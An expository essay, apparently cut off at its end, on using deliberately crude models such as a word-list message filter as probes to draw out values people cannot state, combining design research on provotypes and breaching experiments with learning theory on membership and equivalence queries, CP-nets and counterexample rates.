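# Using a deliberately crude model to find out values people cannot state

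## Values people cannot state, and the idea of showing them something wrong

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want from a system, before or while it is built. Asking people directly works badly when they cannot say what they want but notice at once when a system gets it wrong. Designers in several fields have responded by showing people something imperfect and listening to their complaints. One way to do this is with a crude model, which its builders keep simple on purpose so that its errors are easy to see and react to. The model can be a classifier (a program that sorts cases, such as messages to keep and messages to remove) or a policy (a rule or trained system that chooses actions). A crude model is a probe when someone uses it to learn what people value, whether or not it does its task well.

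The volunteers who run an imaginary neighbourhood forum want a filter for unwelcome messages. When they ask residents what it should remove, most say only "spam" and "abuse". So the volunteers try one filter that removes nothing and another that removes every message containing a word on a short list, such as "sale", "idiot" and "drunk". The first lets through a politely worded post that accuses a local teenager by name of stealing a bicycle. The second removes a notice for the school bake sale and a warning about a drunk driver. Residents object to all three results, though none of them had mentioned accusations, school events or safety warnings. In *Botender*, a study of bots for online communities, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) point out that a banned word can have legitimate uses and that a list can miss related words that do the same harm.

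### Three reasons why a value goes unstated

A tacit value is something a person cares about and acts on but does not state when someone asks. The forum's residents might have kept quiet about a concern for different reasons:

- The value is settled but hard to put into words. A long-serving moderator can tell teasing between old neighbours from the start of a feud, and cannot say how.
- The value is settled but does not come to mind until something violates it. Everyone would agree that a post should not reveal which houses stand empty in August, and nobody thinks to say so.
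- The value has not formed yet. Residents have no view on whether a neighbour may post complaints that a chatbot wrote, because the question has never come up.

The best-known account of knowledge that people cannot put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. In focal knowing, a person attends to a whole, such as the face. In subsidiary knowing, she relies on the particulars, such as the set of the eyes or the line of the chin, to attend to the whole, so she cannot focus on them at the same time. A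 batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. People can sometimes identify the particulars, however. British police had witnesses choose from 550 slides of facial features and assembled a likeness from the choices, though they used it only as one clue among others. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi's theory fits some of his examples better than others and that they do not all share one pattern, so judging whether a message is rude may not work the same way as riding a bicycle.

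Something similar to the police slides happens in design work. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnap and colleagues in which experienced managers looked at machine-generated car designs and began to talk about front overhang and hood slope, which they had noticed before but never put into words. In *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects* (2024), a paper on designing public spaces, an interviewee could not name anything that would recall her Mexican heritage until she saw a mural in a generated image and remembered her mother's stories about her hometown. These images were not wrong in the way a filter is, so the cases support only the weaker claim that something concrete to react to can bring out what a question does not. *Innovating with Generative AI* also questions how far this goes, and for needs that consumers cannot articulate at all, it recommends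 watching how they work around existing products.

Sometimes people have trouble stating a value only because they don't know the term for it. In the pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of social values in Sri Lanka, many respondents marked "political freedom" as not very important, but endorsed it more strongly when a question described a situation in which it was at stake. *LKValues* attributes this to the term being unfamiliar.

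The evidence is firmer for values that do not come to mind. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (2008), people listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. They left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they thought the missing ones were almost as important as those they had listed. A case study at a high-tech firm gave the same result.

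Sociologists have long violated people's unstated expectations in order to reveal them. Breaching experiments, which go back to Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964), disrupt an ordinary scene so that people start talking about expectations they normally act on without comment. Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to watching television in *Experiencing the Future Mundane*. They placed members of the public in a fictional future where AI uses personal data to adapt a film to its audience, and they made the normally invisible machinery part of the experience. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024), a paper on instructions for robots, also recommends looking for unstated expectations where someone breaks them, as well as among people who are still acquiring them, such as infants.

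Prompts can also help people recall forgotten objectives without showing them an error. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) attributed such omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives and not thinking deeply enough within it. In their experiments, people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. The forum's volunteers could use categories in this way before they write any code, by asking about privacy, safety and local trade one at a time.

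People sometimes cannot state a value because they have not formed it yet, and no prompt can retrieve it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them instead of recalling them. He opens with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the third answer comes closest for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments. His main evidence is that equivalent ways of asking produce different answers, as when people choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. He concludes that people who design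 surveys about, say, the worth of clean air should think of themselves as architects helping to build a value rather than archaeologists uncovering one.

Preferences of this kind can be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The chatbot-written complaint is also a realistic example. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators, found that some communities' norms about AI-generated posts were still changing, and that members and moderators could disagree about what was acceptable.

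The three cases look alike from the outside, because in each one a person says nothing, sees the error and objects. But the volunteers should use the objection differently depending on where it comes from. If it comes from a settled value, they can write that value into the filter. If the resident made up her mind on the spot, they have learned which considerations struck her that day, and perhaps little more. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their outputs. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place such ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them) through constructed preferences to genuine ones. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. By their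 criteria, a genuine preference lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with her related attitudes. The volunteers can easily check the first two by asking the resident again a week later about a similar message in different words.

### The method as a loop

Put together, the method has five steps.

1. **Build a crude model.** The volunteers write the word-list filter in an afternoon.
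2. **Show or deploy it.** They publish a list of last month's messages that the filter would have removed, or they switch it on.
3. **Collect reactions.** A resident points to the drunk-driver warning and says it should have stayed. Her example is a counterexample, a case that the model gets wrong and a person points out.
4. **Infer the value behind the reactions.** The volunteers guess that residents want safety warnings to get through however they are worded, and they put that guess to the residents.
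5. **Revise or discard the model.** They add an exception and go round again, or they throw the filter away and keep what they have learned.

Most of the difficulty is in inferring the value from the objection. The resident's objection fits the rule "keep safety warnings", but it fits "keep anything about traffic" or "drunk is not a rude word" equally well. Polanyi noticed this gap in ostensive definition, which explains a term by pointing at instances and leaves the listener to work out what they have in common. The philosopher Stephen Turner (1989), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Problem of Computer Modelling Cognitive Processes in Science*, agreed that tacit assumptions come to light when a procedure fails, or when we meet people who do things differently. But he argued that many descriptions of the assumption will account for the same failure, and that which assumptions come to light depends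 on the comparison someone happened to make. Turner compared the search to turning over rocks to look for salamanders, which is a good way to find some but can't give a count of all those in the area. Similarly, a word-list filter will reveal values that a single word can violate, but it won't give the volunteers an estimate of how many others remain.

They also cannot simply ask the resident for her reason and write it down. Polanyi reports experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock, but they named the wrong syllables when the experimenters questioned them. People's standards can also shift as they work through the cases, which researchers call criteria drift.

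### Crude on purpose, and showing as against acting

A probe and an ordinary first draft are both crude, but they differ in purpose. A team with a first draft hopes that it is roughly right and treats each error as a defect to fix. If the team is building a probe, it wants errors that an outsider can understand, so it chooses a simple design and is willing to discard it. Designers already have words for this. *Materials in Participatory Design Processes* (2017) credits Mogensen, writing in 1992, with the "provotype", a prototype that provokes. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) put a provotype of new user controls into a TikTok-style feed to start discussion, with no intention of moving towards production, and likened it to the "sacrificial concepts" of the design firm IDEO. *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (2023)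 makes much the same distinction between probes, which designers use to find inspiration in people's reactions, and prototypes, which they use to test a specific idea.

A probe still has to work to some degree. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a design probe as a scaled-down but usable artefact, and aims for a system that is "approximately correct". It compares this to early petrol gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed the driver whether there was any fuel left. A filter that deleted messages at random would annoy everyone and teach the volunteers very little, because residents couldn't tell what it was for.

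The second step of the loop can mean either showing people a model's outputs or letting the model act. If the volunteers publish a list of what the filter would have removed, the forum carries on as before and a bad decision causes only a few minutes' irritation. If they switch the filter on, they hear from people who would never have read the list and learn which errors people mind enough to complain about, but someone may miss the warning about the driver. *Breaching the Future* (2019) traces breaching experiments in design back to Steve Mann's performances with wearable cameras in 2002. It urges caution about deliberately disrupting a social setting in which the researcher is a guest, and its own experiments were moved into workshops. Crabtree and colleagues likewise hold that a breaching experiment need not cause trouble, provided that it calls into question what people take for granted.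 It is therefore sensible to start by showing people the outputs, at least where a mistake could hurt somebody.

### How direct the evidence is

No published study appears to have tested the whole loop, using a deliberately crude model and checking the inferred values at the end. Most of the evidence concerns single parts of it. The study closest to a full test is *Botender*, in which Kuo and colleagues built a system that lets members of a community on the chat platform Discord write instructions for a bot and see how it would behave in "case-based provocations". A language model invents these situations to expose ambiguous or overly narrow wording, or unwanted effects on the community. In an online experiment, 90 people each judged five provocations and five ordinary test cases for the same bot. They gave the provocations higher average scores for revealing ways to improve the instructions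 (4.1 against 3.5) and for showing where people might disagree (3.9 against 3.2). In a field study, 31 members of six communities used the system for five days. They saved 800 cases and put 69 bot tasks into service, and the provocations prompted many of their edits.

This is good evidence that well-chosen errors help people see what their instructions left out, but weaker evidence for using crude models, because the bot ran on GPT-4.1, a capable language model, and its mistakes were found through a deliberate search. The 90 raters judged whether a case looked revealing, but nobody checked whether the revised instructions matched what the communities cared about. The field study had no comparison group.

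A smaller study comes closer to the neighbourhood forum. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Group Rules with AI*, watched 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India ask Meta's chatbot to draft rules for them. Most gave it a single line of instruction and got back 12 to 15 generic rules, which served as a fairly crude model, though nobody had planned one. The administrator of a neighbourhood group changed a blanket ban on business promotions to allow those from within the community. Another deleted a rule that relatives should support each other "through thick and thin", because in his family this went without saying. A third deleted a rule about permanent bans because the members were all good friends. In each case, a wrong or clumsy rule prompted the administrator to express a view he had not put in his request. The drafts helped less with rules they left out. One man had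 banned sexual content from his group after an incident, but the chatbot's list did not include the ban and he failed to put it back.

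## How much a single error can reveal

A blanket ban on business promotions was enough to make one WhatsApp administrator say that local traders were welcome in his group. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that counts how many examples or answers a learner needs, offers a way to measure what such a correction is worth. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out the standard model. A learner has to identify an unknown set, the target, from a list of possible sets. On the neighbourhood forum, the volunteers are the learner, and the target is the set of messages that residents want removed. The volunteers can use two kinds of query:

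- A membership query names a single case. The answer is "yes" if the case belongs to the target and "no" if it does not.
- An equivalence query puts forward a whole set. The answer is "yes" if that set is exactly the target. Otherwise the answer is "no" together with a counterexample, which is a case that belongs to one of the two sets but not to both.

A counterexample can therefore be a message that the filter wrongly keeps or one that it wrongly removes. Angluin illustrates this with poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A learner might propose the rule "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", and the counterexample could be a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. She makes no assumption about which counterexample the learner receives, so a method has to work even with the least helpful ones.

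### One hidden item

Suppose the target contains only one item out of 2ⁿ. On the forum, n could be the number of yes/no features that describe a message, and residents might object to a single combination of them. Ten features make 1,024 combinations. If the volunteers ask about one combination at a time, each "no" rules out only that one, and in the worst case they hear "no" 1,023 times before a single candidate is left. In general, they may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. Proposing filters that each remove one combination is no better, because residents can always reply that the removed combination should have stayed.

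If the volunteers propose a filter that removes nothing, its only possible error is missing the one item it should remove, so the counterexample must be that item. Angluin (1990) pointed this out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*. Maass and Turan (1992) remark in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models* that allowing this one extra hypothesis sharply reduces the number of counterexamples, from n − 1 to 1 for n items.

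The extra information comes from the person who replies. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whereas picking out one combination from 1,024 carries ten bits. The resident did the volunteers' searching for them when she came across the message, and she does not have to explain what is wrong with it. Counterexamples are therefore useful for finding tacit values, because nobody needs to have thought of the case in advance.

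The shortcut depends on proposing a rule that cannot be right. Residents object to exactly one combination, so "remove nothing" is not a possible target. Volunteers who could propose only filters that might be correct would be back at 2ⁿ − 1 proposals. Angluin restricts the learner this way in most of her 1988 paper, and the restriction can be useful, for example to keep the rule readable, but someone building a probe doesn't have to accept it.

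Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that the restriction also matters less if counterexamples arrive at random. A filter that removes the wrong combination makes two errors, removing that combination and missing the right one. If the two errors are equally likely to come back as the counterexample, each counterexample has a one in two chance of revealing the right combination, so two are enough on average. They prove that, with random counterexamples, the average number of queries for any finite class of rules stays in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For the hidden item this number is 1, however many items there are.

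### Letting the remaining rules vote

Putting forward "nothing" is a special case of a strategy that Angluin calls majority vote and others call the halving algorithm. The learner starts with a list of N candidate rules and repeats two steps:

1. Put forward a filter that removes a message whenever more than half of the remaining candidates would remove it.
2. When a counterexample comes back, delete every candidate that gets that message wrong.

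When the filter is wrong about a message, at least half of the remaining candidates agreed with it, and the error eliminates them. The learner therefore needs at most log₂ N counterexamples, rounded down, for N candidates, which is ten for 1,024 candidates. In the hidden-item problem, only one candidate would remove any given message, so the majority favors removing nothing, and the first counterexample identifies the correct candidate.

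Maass and Turan use this bound to compare the two kinds of query. A series of k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules, so membership queries alone need at least log₂ N questions in the worst case. The halving algorithm needs at most log₂ N counterexamples. Therefore, in the worst case, a learner who can propose any set needs no more counterexamples than a learner limited to membership queries needs questions.

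However, majority vote is hard to use as a probe. Angluin notes that keeping a list of all the remaining rules is infeasible in most domains. The vote can also produce nonsense. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning how someone ranks a set of options. Most of the remaining rankings may put A above B, most may put B above C, and most may put C above A, so the combined result is not a ranking.

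The majority vote does not always need the fewest counterexamples, either. Maass and Turan constructed a class of rules in which many items share a tag. A learner who starts with "nothing" needs at most two counterexamples. The majority vote may need a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, because it keeps including the most common remaining tag, and learning that this tag is wrong rules out only about half of the candidates. In other problems, the simplest hypothesis does badly. Suppose the volunteers want to know how many posts a day one person may make, between 1 and 64. If they always set the lowest limit that fits the complaints so far, they may have to raise it 63 times. They need at most six corrections if they instead set the limit halfway between the highest number they know is acceptable and the lowest they know is too many. A crude filter is therefore informative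 only if any error it could make would rule out many candidates.

### A filter with ten features

A more realistic target is an "and" rule, which removes a message if it meets every condition on a list. Suppose the volunteers record ten yes/no features of each message: whether it names a resident, makes an accusation, comes from an official source, includes a photo, contains a link, mentions a price, contains a swear word, replies to another post, comes from a new member or is written all in capitals. Residents want to remove messages that name a resident, make an accusation and do not come from an official source, but they cannot state this rule.

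Angluin's method for such rules starts with all twenty possible conditions, including both "includes a photo" and "does not include a photo". No message can meet both, so this filter removes nothing. Whenever a resident reports a message that the filter missed, the volunteers strike out the conditions that the message fails. It might go like this:

| Missed message | Conditions struck out | Conditions left |
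|---|---|---|
| The polite post accusing a teenager of theft, with a photo | One from each of the ten pairs | 10 |
| A reply, without a photo, accusing a neighbour of dumping rubbish | "Includes a photo", "is not a reply" | 8 |
| A new member's accusation, in capitals and with swearing | "Not from a new member", "no capitals", "no swear word" | 5 |
| A complaint that a local plumber overcharged, with his price and a link to the invoice | "No price", "no link" | 3 |

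The residents chose helpful counterexamples here, and four were enough. The first counterexample always strikes out exactly ten conditions, because a message meets one condition in each pair and fails the other. The conditions in the residents' real rule survive every round, since any message they want removed meets all of them. The filter is therefore never too broad, so each later counterexample must be another missed message, which fails at least one of the remaining conditions. In the worst case, the filter loses the remaining ten conditions one at a time, so 1 + 10 = 11 counterexamples are enough. If the real rule has three conditions, the maximum is 1 + 7 = 8. The halving bound alone would guarantee only that 15 are enough, since a rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules.

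Membership queries alone may take far longer. There are 1,024 "and" rules that set a condition on all ten features, and each removes exactly one combination. If the residents' rule is one of these, the volunteers are again looking for a hidden item and may have to ask 1,023 questions. Angluin shows that letting people reject whole rules as well doesn't help if they say only "wrong" and give no example. The volunteers therefore learn very little from a resident who writes that the filter is useless. A link to a message that the filter missed cuts the candidates from 59,049 to 1,024, because for each feature the rule must either ignore it or agree with that message.

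The volunteers can find the right rule among those 1,024 with ten questions, changing one feature of the reported post each time. For example, they ask whether the post about the teenager should still be removed if it had no photo. If residents say yes, the rule ignores photos, because a rule that required one would no longer apply. If they say no, the photo is one of the conditions. One counterexample and ten questions therefore replace 1,023 questions. Angluin calls a teacher who can answer both kinds of query "minimally adequate".

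The figure of 1,023 is a worst case, and the usual saving is smaller. If the rule has only three conditions, one combination in eight meets them all. Volunteers who asked about combinations at random would need eight questions on average to find one, and could then continue with the same ten. A counterexample saves the most work when the offending cases are rare among those the volunteers would think to ask about.

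The ten follow-up questions also need test cases that make sense. Angluin mentions X-rays of possible tumours, where a system may struggle to generate a realistic image with exactly the features a question requires. The volunteers can easily delete a photo from a post, but they would find it harder to rewrite a neighbour's rant as a police notice without changing anything else.

### Preferences that depend on one another

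"And" rules suit this approach unusually well. But people's preferences often depend on circumstances, and errors alone can reveal too little about such preferences. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, studied CP-nets, which are diagrams of these preferences. In their example, a robot lays out evening clothes for a woman called Susan. She always prefers a black jacket to a white one, and black trousers to white. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they differ. In the CP-net, arrows run from the jacket and the trousers to the shirt, and each garment has a table of her preferences. A CP-net is acyclic if no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

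Here a membership query asks whether Susan prefers one outfit to another. An equivalence query proposes a whole network, and a counterexample is a pair of outfits that the network ranks in the wrong order. Koriche and Zanuttini proved that no method using equivalence queries alone can identify every acyclic CP-net with a number of queries that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of attributes and the size of the network. This holds even if the two outfits in each counterexample differ in only one garment.

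Their proof uses a family of networks in which one preference depends on a small, unknown group of other attributes. For any network of reasonable size that the learner proposes, there is a counterexample consistent with nearly every candidate in the family, so an unhelpful reply rules out hardly any of them. This technique comes from Angluin, who called such cases "approximate fingerprints" and stressed that her results depend critically on how the learner may represent a hypothesis. The result here also depends on that, because the learner has to propose a CP-net. The halving bound would still hold for a learner who could propose anything, but a majority vote among CP-nets need not be a CP-net, or anything else that Susan could read.

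The robot can solve this problem with membership queries. Suppose one evening Susan swaps the white shirt for a red one, and on another she swaps red for white. The robot now knows that her choice of shirt depends on something it has missed. It takes the first outfit, changes half of the other garments to match the second, and asks which shirt she would prefer. Her answer shows which half contains a cause, and the robot divides that half again. With n attributes, finding each arrow takes at most log₂ n questions, rounded up.

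In total, the robot needs at most one more equivalence query than the size of the network (its rules plus its arrows), and at most log₂ n questions per arrow, rounded up, where n is the number of attributes. Susan's outfits have six items, but only the jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her. Her network has six rules and two arrows, so nine equivalence queries and six questions are enough. With 1,000 attributes, each arrow would still take only ten questions. The guarantee holds if every attribute has just two values, the network is acyclic, and the two options in each counterexample differ in a single attribute. It also assumes perfectly reliable answers, as *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) points out.

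The forum filter and Susan's robot use errors and questions in the same way. The error shows that something is missing, often something the learner might never have thought to ask about. The learner then asks a few well-chosen questions to find out what it is.

### Whether anyone can answer an equivalence query

Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, call equivalence queries "quite unnatural" for finding out what people prefer. They study auctions in which people bid for bundles of items, since a left shoe and a right shoe may be worth much more together than apart. An auctioneer can reasonably ask a bidder what she would pay for one bundle, which is a membership query. For an equivalence query, he would have to show her a table of her supposed values for every bundle and ask whether they were all right. With ten items, the table would have 1,023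 entries. He also doesn't need the whole table, because he only has to decide who should get what.

Angluin had a similar worry about human experts and suggested testing a rule on random cases instead. The learner draws cases one by one, asks the expert to classify each, and treats the first case on which the expert and the rule disagree as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the rule as probably close enough. Under her scheme, volunteers who want to be 95% sure of ending up with a filter that is wrong about less than 1% of messages would need to make 369 judgements for the first check. Each later check would need about 69 more than the one before.

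In *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, Lahaie and Parkes (2004) show how an auctioneer can replace an equivalence query with an offer, which people find easier to answer. He works out prices from his current estimate of a bidder's values and offers her a bundle at those prices. She either accepts it or names a bundle she would rather have. If she names another, his estimate must be wrong about at least one of the two bundles, and he can ask her what each is worth.

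A deployed model makes offers of this kind all the time. Residents never see the filter's rule, but they live with its decisions and object to some of them. When users of a language model flag a response, Braverman and colleagues treat it as a counterexample to the whole model. They also show that hearing only "wrong", without the correct answer, can mean more queries are needed when there are many possible answers. If a filter only keeps or removes messages, "wrong" implies the correction. If it had k possible actions, such as hiding, delaying or labelling a message, the number of queries could grow by a factor of about k log k.

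A deployed model gets a reliable answer only when the answer is "no", because an objection is a real counterexample. Silence doesn't reliably mean "yes", since residents may not have met the error yet, or may have met it and said nothing. Koriche and Zanuttini note that a system that learns by watching someone's choices will never make more mistakes than the worst-case number of equivalence queries, but this doesn't limit how long the volunteers wait between reports.

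### Waiting for someone to notice

Suppose a share q of messages shows a given error, and residents report each appearance with probability p. Each message then leads to a report with probability qp, and if the messages are independent, the first report takes 1/(qp) messages on average. If one message in a hundred shows the error (q = 0.01) and residents report a fifth of these (p = 0.2), the average wait is 1/0.002 = 500 messages. The chance that 1,000 messages pass without a report is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

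On a forum with 50 messages a day, the first report would take ten days on average. The chance of still having no report would fall to 5% after about 1,500 messages, or a month. If each of the 11 counterexamples in the worst case took 500 messages, the volunteers would need 110 days, though later errors would probably be rarer than the first, which would lengthen the wait.

The volunteers could also misread a long wait before the first error report. Braverman and colleagues observe that if the first counterexample in a random sample comes after n cases, the error rate is probably around 1/n. A first report after 500 messages would then suggest an error rate of 0.2%. But residents in this example report only one error in five, so the true rate is 1%.

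A reporting rate of a fifth may be too high. The Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* charts survey figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published in May 2026. After coming across harmful content, 12% of the children used a platform's reporting tool, while 47% ignored the content or scrolled past. With p = 0.12, the average wait rises to 833 messages and the chance of hearing nothing in 1,000 messages to 30%. These are children on large platforms, so the figure is only a rough guide to adults on a small forum.

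The value of p also depends on how many people see the error. If ten residents read an offensive post and each independently has a 12% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 72%. When the filter wrongly removes a post, perhaps only its author notices. The volunteers can raise p by publishing the filter's decisions and asking residents to look for mistakes.

### Where people depart from the model

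All these counts assume a fixed target, but people's standards can change as they see more cases. The method for "and" rules is fragile when standards change, because it never restores a condition it has struck out. Suppose a resident in a bad mood reports a police appeal that names a local suspect. The volunteers strike out "does not come from an official source", and the filter then removes police appeals. When residents complain, the method has no step for narrowing the rule again.

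The mathematics does not require people to have made up their minds beforehand, though. Maass and Turan point out that the bounds are the same if the target takes shape with each reply, and Braverman and colleagues likewise allow it to change between rounds. It only has to fit every counterexample given so far. The theory therefore also covers constructed preferences, provided that the person never goes back on an earlier answer. But the volunteers cannot use it to tell whether they have uncovered a value or helped to create one.

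The counts also assume truthful answers. Blum and colleagues can defend this assumption for auctions, where well-designed charges make honesty each bidder's best strategy. A forum has no similar incentive, and a resident may report a post because she dislikes its author. Two honest residents may also disagree, and then there is no single target to find. Other people will not answer. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyses people who decline to judge difficult cases until they have seen enough of them to decide, and finds that learning is still possible but takes more queries.

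Finally, the model has to be able to represent the rule. Suppose two messages have the same ten features, but residents want to keep one because it is teasing between old friends and remove the other because it is part of a feud. No filter built on those features can get both right, however many counterexamples the volunteers collect. A pair like this shows the volunteers that their list is missing a feature, but they still have to work out which one.

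## Choosing how the model should be wrong

Anyone who builds a probe has to decide what kind of mistakes it should make, because people can object only to the mistakes they see. The forum's volunteers could choose among several designs:

| Design | Errors it makes | Values these can bring out | Values they leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer: remove nothing | Misses only | What residents want removed | What they want to protect from removal |
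| Single-feature rule: remove any message with a listed word | Removes harmless messages with the word, misses bad ones without it | Exceptions, such as safety warnings | What they want to protect among messages without the word |
| A few weighted concepts: add up scores for rudeness, accusation and advertising | Strikes the wrong balance, or ignores something that matters | Considerations missing from the list, and how much each should count | Distinctions within a concept, such as teasing and feuding |
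| Random setting: draw the filter's strictness by lot | Too much or too little of one thing | The amount people prefer | Anything the setting does not change |
| Ordinary model on chosen cases | Rare errors that a search turns up | Exceptions and disagreements that nobody foresaw | Problems the search does not look for |

### One answer or one feature

"Remove nothing" was the best first proposal when residents objected to a single combination of features, but its only mistakes are messages it should have removed. Residents can point those out, but they have no reason to mention the bake sale notice, because the filter leaves it up. "Remove everything" would prompt them to say what they want to protect. However, most messages on a forum are harmless, so almost every decision would be a mistake, and the volunteers would mainly learn that residents want most messages kept.

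People do not always mind misses and false alarms equally. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues on a program that looked for meeting requests and was right only half the time. People who expected it to avoid false alarms thought it less accurate, and accepted it less readily, than people who expected it to avoid misses. On a forum, people could easily mind false alarms more, since a wrong removal silences somebody.

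A single-feature rule makes errors in both directions, and people can usually see why. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, used a slightly more complex model with the same advantage. They trained a basic classifier to tell history textbooks from computer science textbooks, then reversed its treatment of three words, so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. Beside each decision, they showed the five words that had contributed most to it, so people could see why a passage about computer hardware was classified as history. Seeing the reason for an error lets volunteers object to the rule as well as the result.

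### A few weighted concepts

Lam, Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sketching*, built a tool for making rough classifiers out of concepts, which are ideas that people can name, such as profanity or sarcasm. They took the idea from designers, whose sketches are quick, plentiful and short on detail. Making a sketch takes three steps:

1. The user types a concept and chooses whether to look for it in text or in images.
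2. A general-purpose model scores every example for that concept, with no training examples. For text, GPT-3, an early large language model, answers yes or no. For images, CLIP, which learned from pairs of pictures and text, measures how closely the picture fits the word.
3. The tool combines the scores into one prediction. By default it uses linear regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the user's own ratings. A user who has no ratings can set the weights by hand.

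The user then sees each prediction beside her own rating and can look for the largest disagreements.

The forum's volunteers could do this on paper. Suppose they give accusation a weight of 0.5, naming a resident 0.3 and swearing 0.2, and remove any post that scores above 0.6. The polite post about the bicycle thief scores 0.8, so the filter removes it. A police appeal that names a local suspect also scores 0.8, and when residents protest its removal, the volunteers learn that it matters who is speaking.

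Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 17 machine-learning practitioners. Each rated 40 internet memes on whether a social media site should remove them, then spent about half an hour building sketches from 20 of them. On average, participants made 12 concepts and four sketches. Each had listed at least three ideas beforehand, and all of the participants went beyond their lists. Errors often prompted the new ideas. One participant's sketch combined racism and sex but wrongly flagged jokes, so the participant began to explore humour. Another moved from profanity to racism, noticed that much of the hatred was aimed at Muslims, and added Islamophobia.

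The sketches also exposed gaps in the way the researchers had set up the problem:

- The sample had no homophobic or transphobic memes. Lam and colleagues checked 170 examples from the full training set and found that only 1.8% were homophobic and 1.2% transphobic.
- The memes looked unlike those that people now post, so a model trained on them might fail in practice.
- Participants' own ratings were inconsistent and leaned heavily towards keeping.
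- The pictures were often harmless, and the text carried most of the meaning.

The check against the full training set is the strongest of these results, because it does not depend on participants' opinions of the tool. The growth in the number of ideas is weaker evidence, because there was no comparison group and people who start with three ideas will probably think of more in half an hour whatever tool they use.

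A sketch can go wrong because a concept is missing or because the tool scores a concept badly, and users may not be able to tell which. When GPT-3 labelled a text with a concept, human raters agreed only about 55% of the time. A current language model would do better, but users could still confuse the two problems. Participants often gave up on an idea if the first wording failed, because they assumed that the model could not understand it, and a real concern can be lost this way. Others patched single errors with very narrow concepts that had little to do with the overall task. Many participants had marked so few memes for removal that their sketches accidentally became constant answers, keeping every meme.

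Weighted concepts can also reveal a gap between what someone says and does. In a demonstration, Lam and colleagues fitted a sketch to a food reviewer's past ratings. The reviewer had ranked presentation and atmosphere just below taste and quality, but the sketch gave both of them strongly negative weights. The reviewer concluded that presentation and atmosphere had influenced the ratings less than intended. The weights could also be negative because the concepts overlap, so a result like this is best treated as something to ask the person about.

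### A setting chosen at random

Some values concern how much of something people want. Residents may feel that a filter is too strict without being able to say how strict it should be. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (Medlar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for such cases called collective criticism. It relies on critiques, which are reactions that identify how an output is wrong, such as "too spicy".

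The researcher sets one parameter at random within a workable range, lets a person try the result, and asks whether it was too much or too little. The answer gives a censored interval, which is a range with only one known end. Suppose the forum's filter scores each message for rudeness from 0 to 100 and removes those above a limit. The volunteers randomly draw a limit of 70 for one resident, who finds the filter too lenient. Her preferred limit must be below 70, but they do not know how far below. Another resident finds a limit of 30 too strict, so his preferred limit must be above 30.

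Interval regression estimates the average preference from many such ranges. It assumes that people's preferred limits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a resident finds a limit p too high is then Φ((p − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probability that she finds it too low is 1 − Φ((p − μ)/σ). The log likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers that people actually gave:

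ln L(μ, σ) = Σ ln Φ((pᵢ − μ)/σ) + Σ ln[1 − Φ((pᵢ − μ)/σ)]

The first sum covers everyone who said "too high" and the second covers everyone who said "too low". The estimates are the μ and σ that maximize the total.

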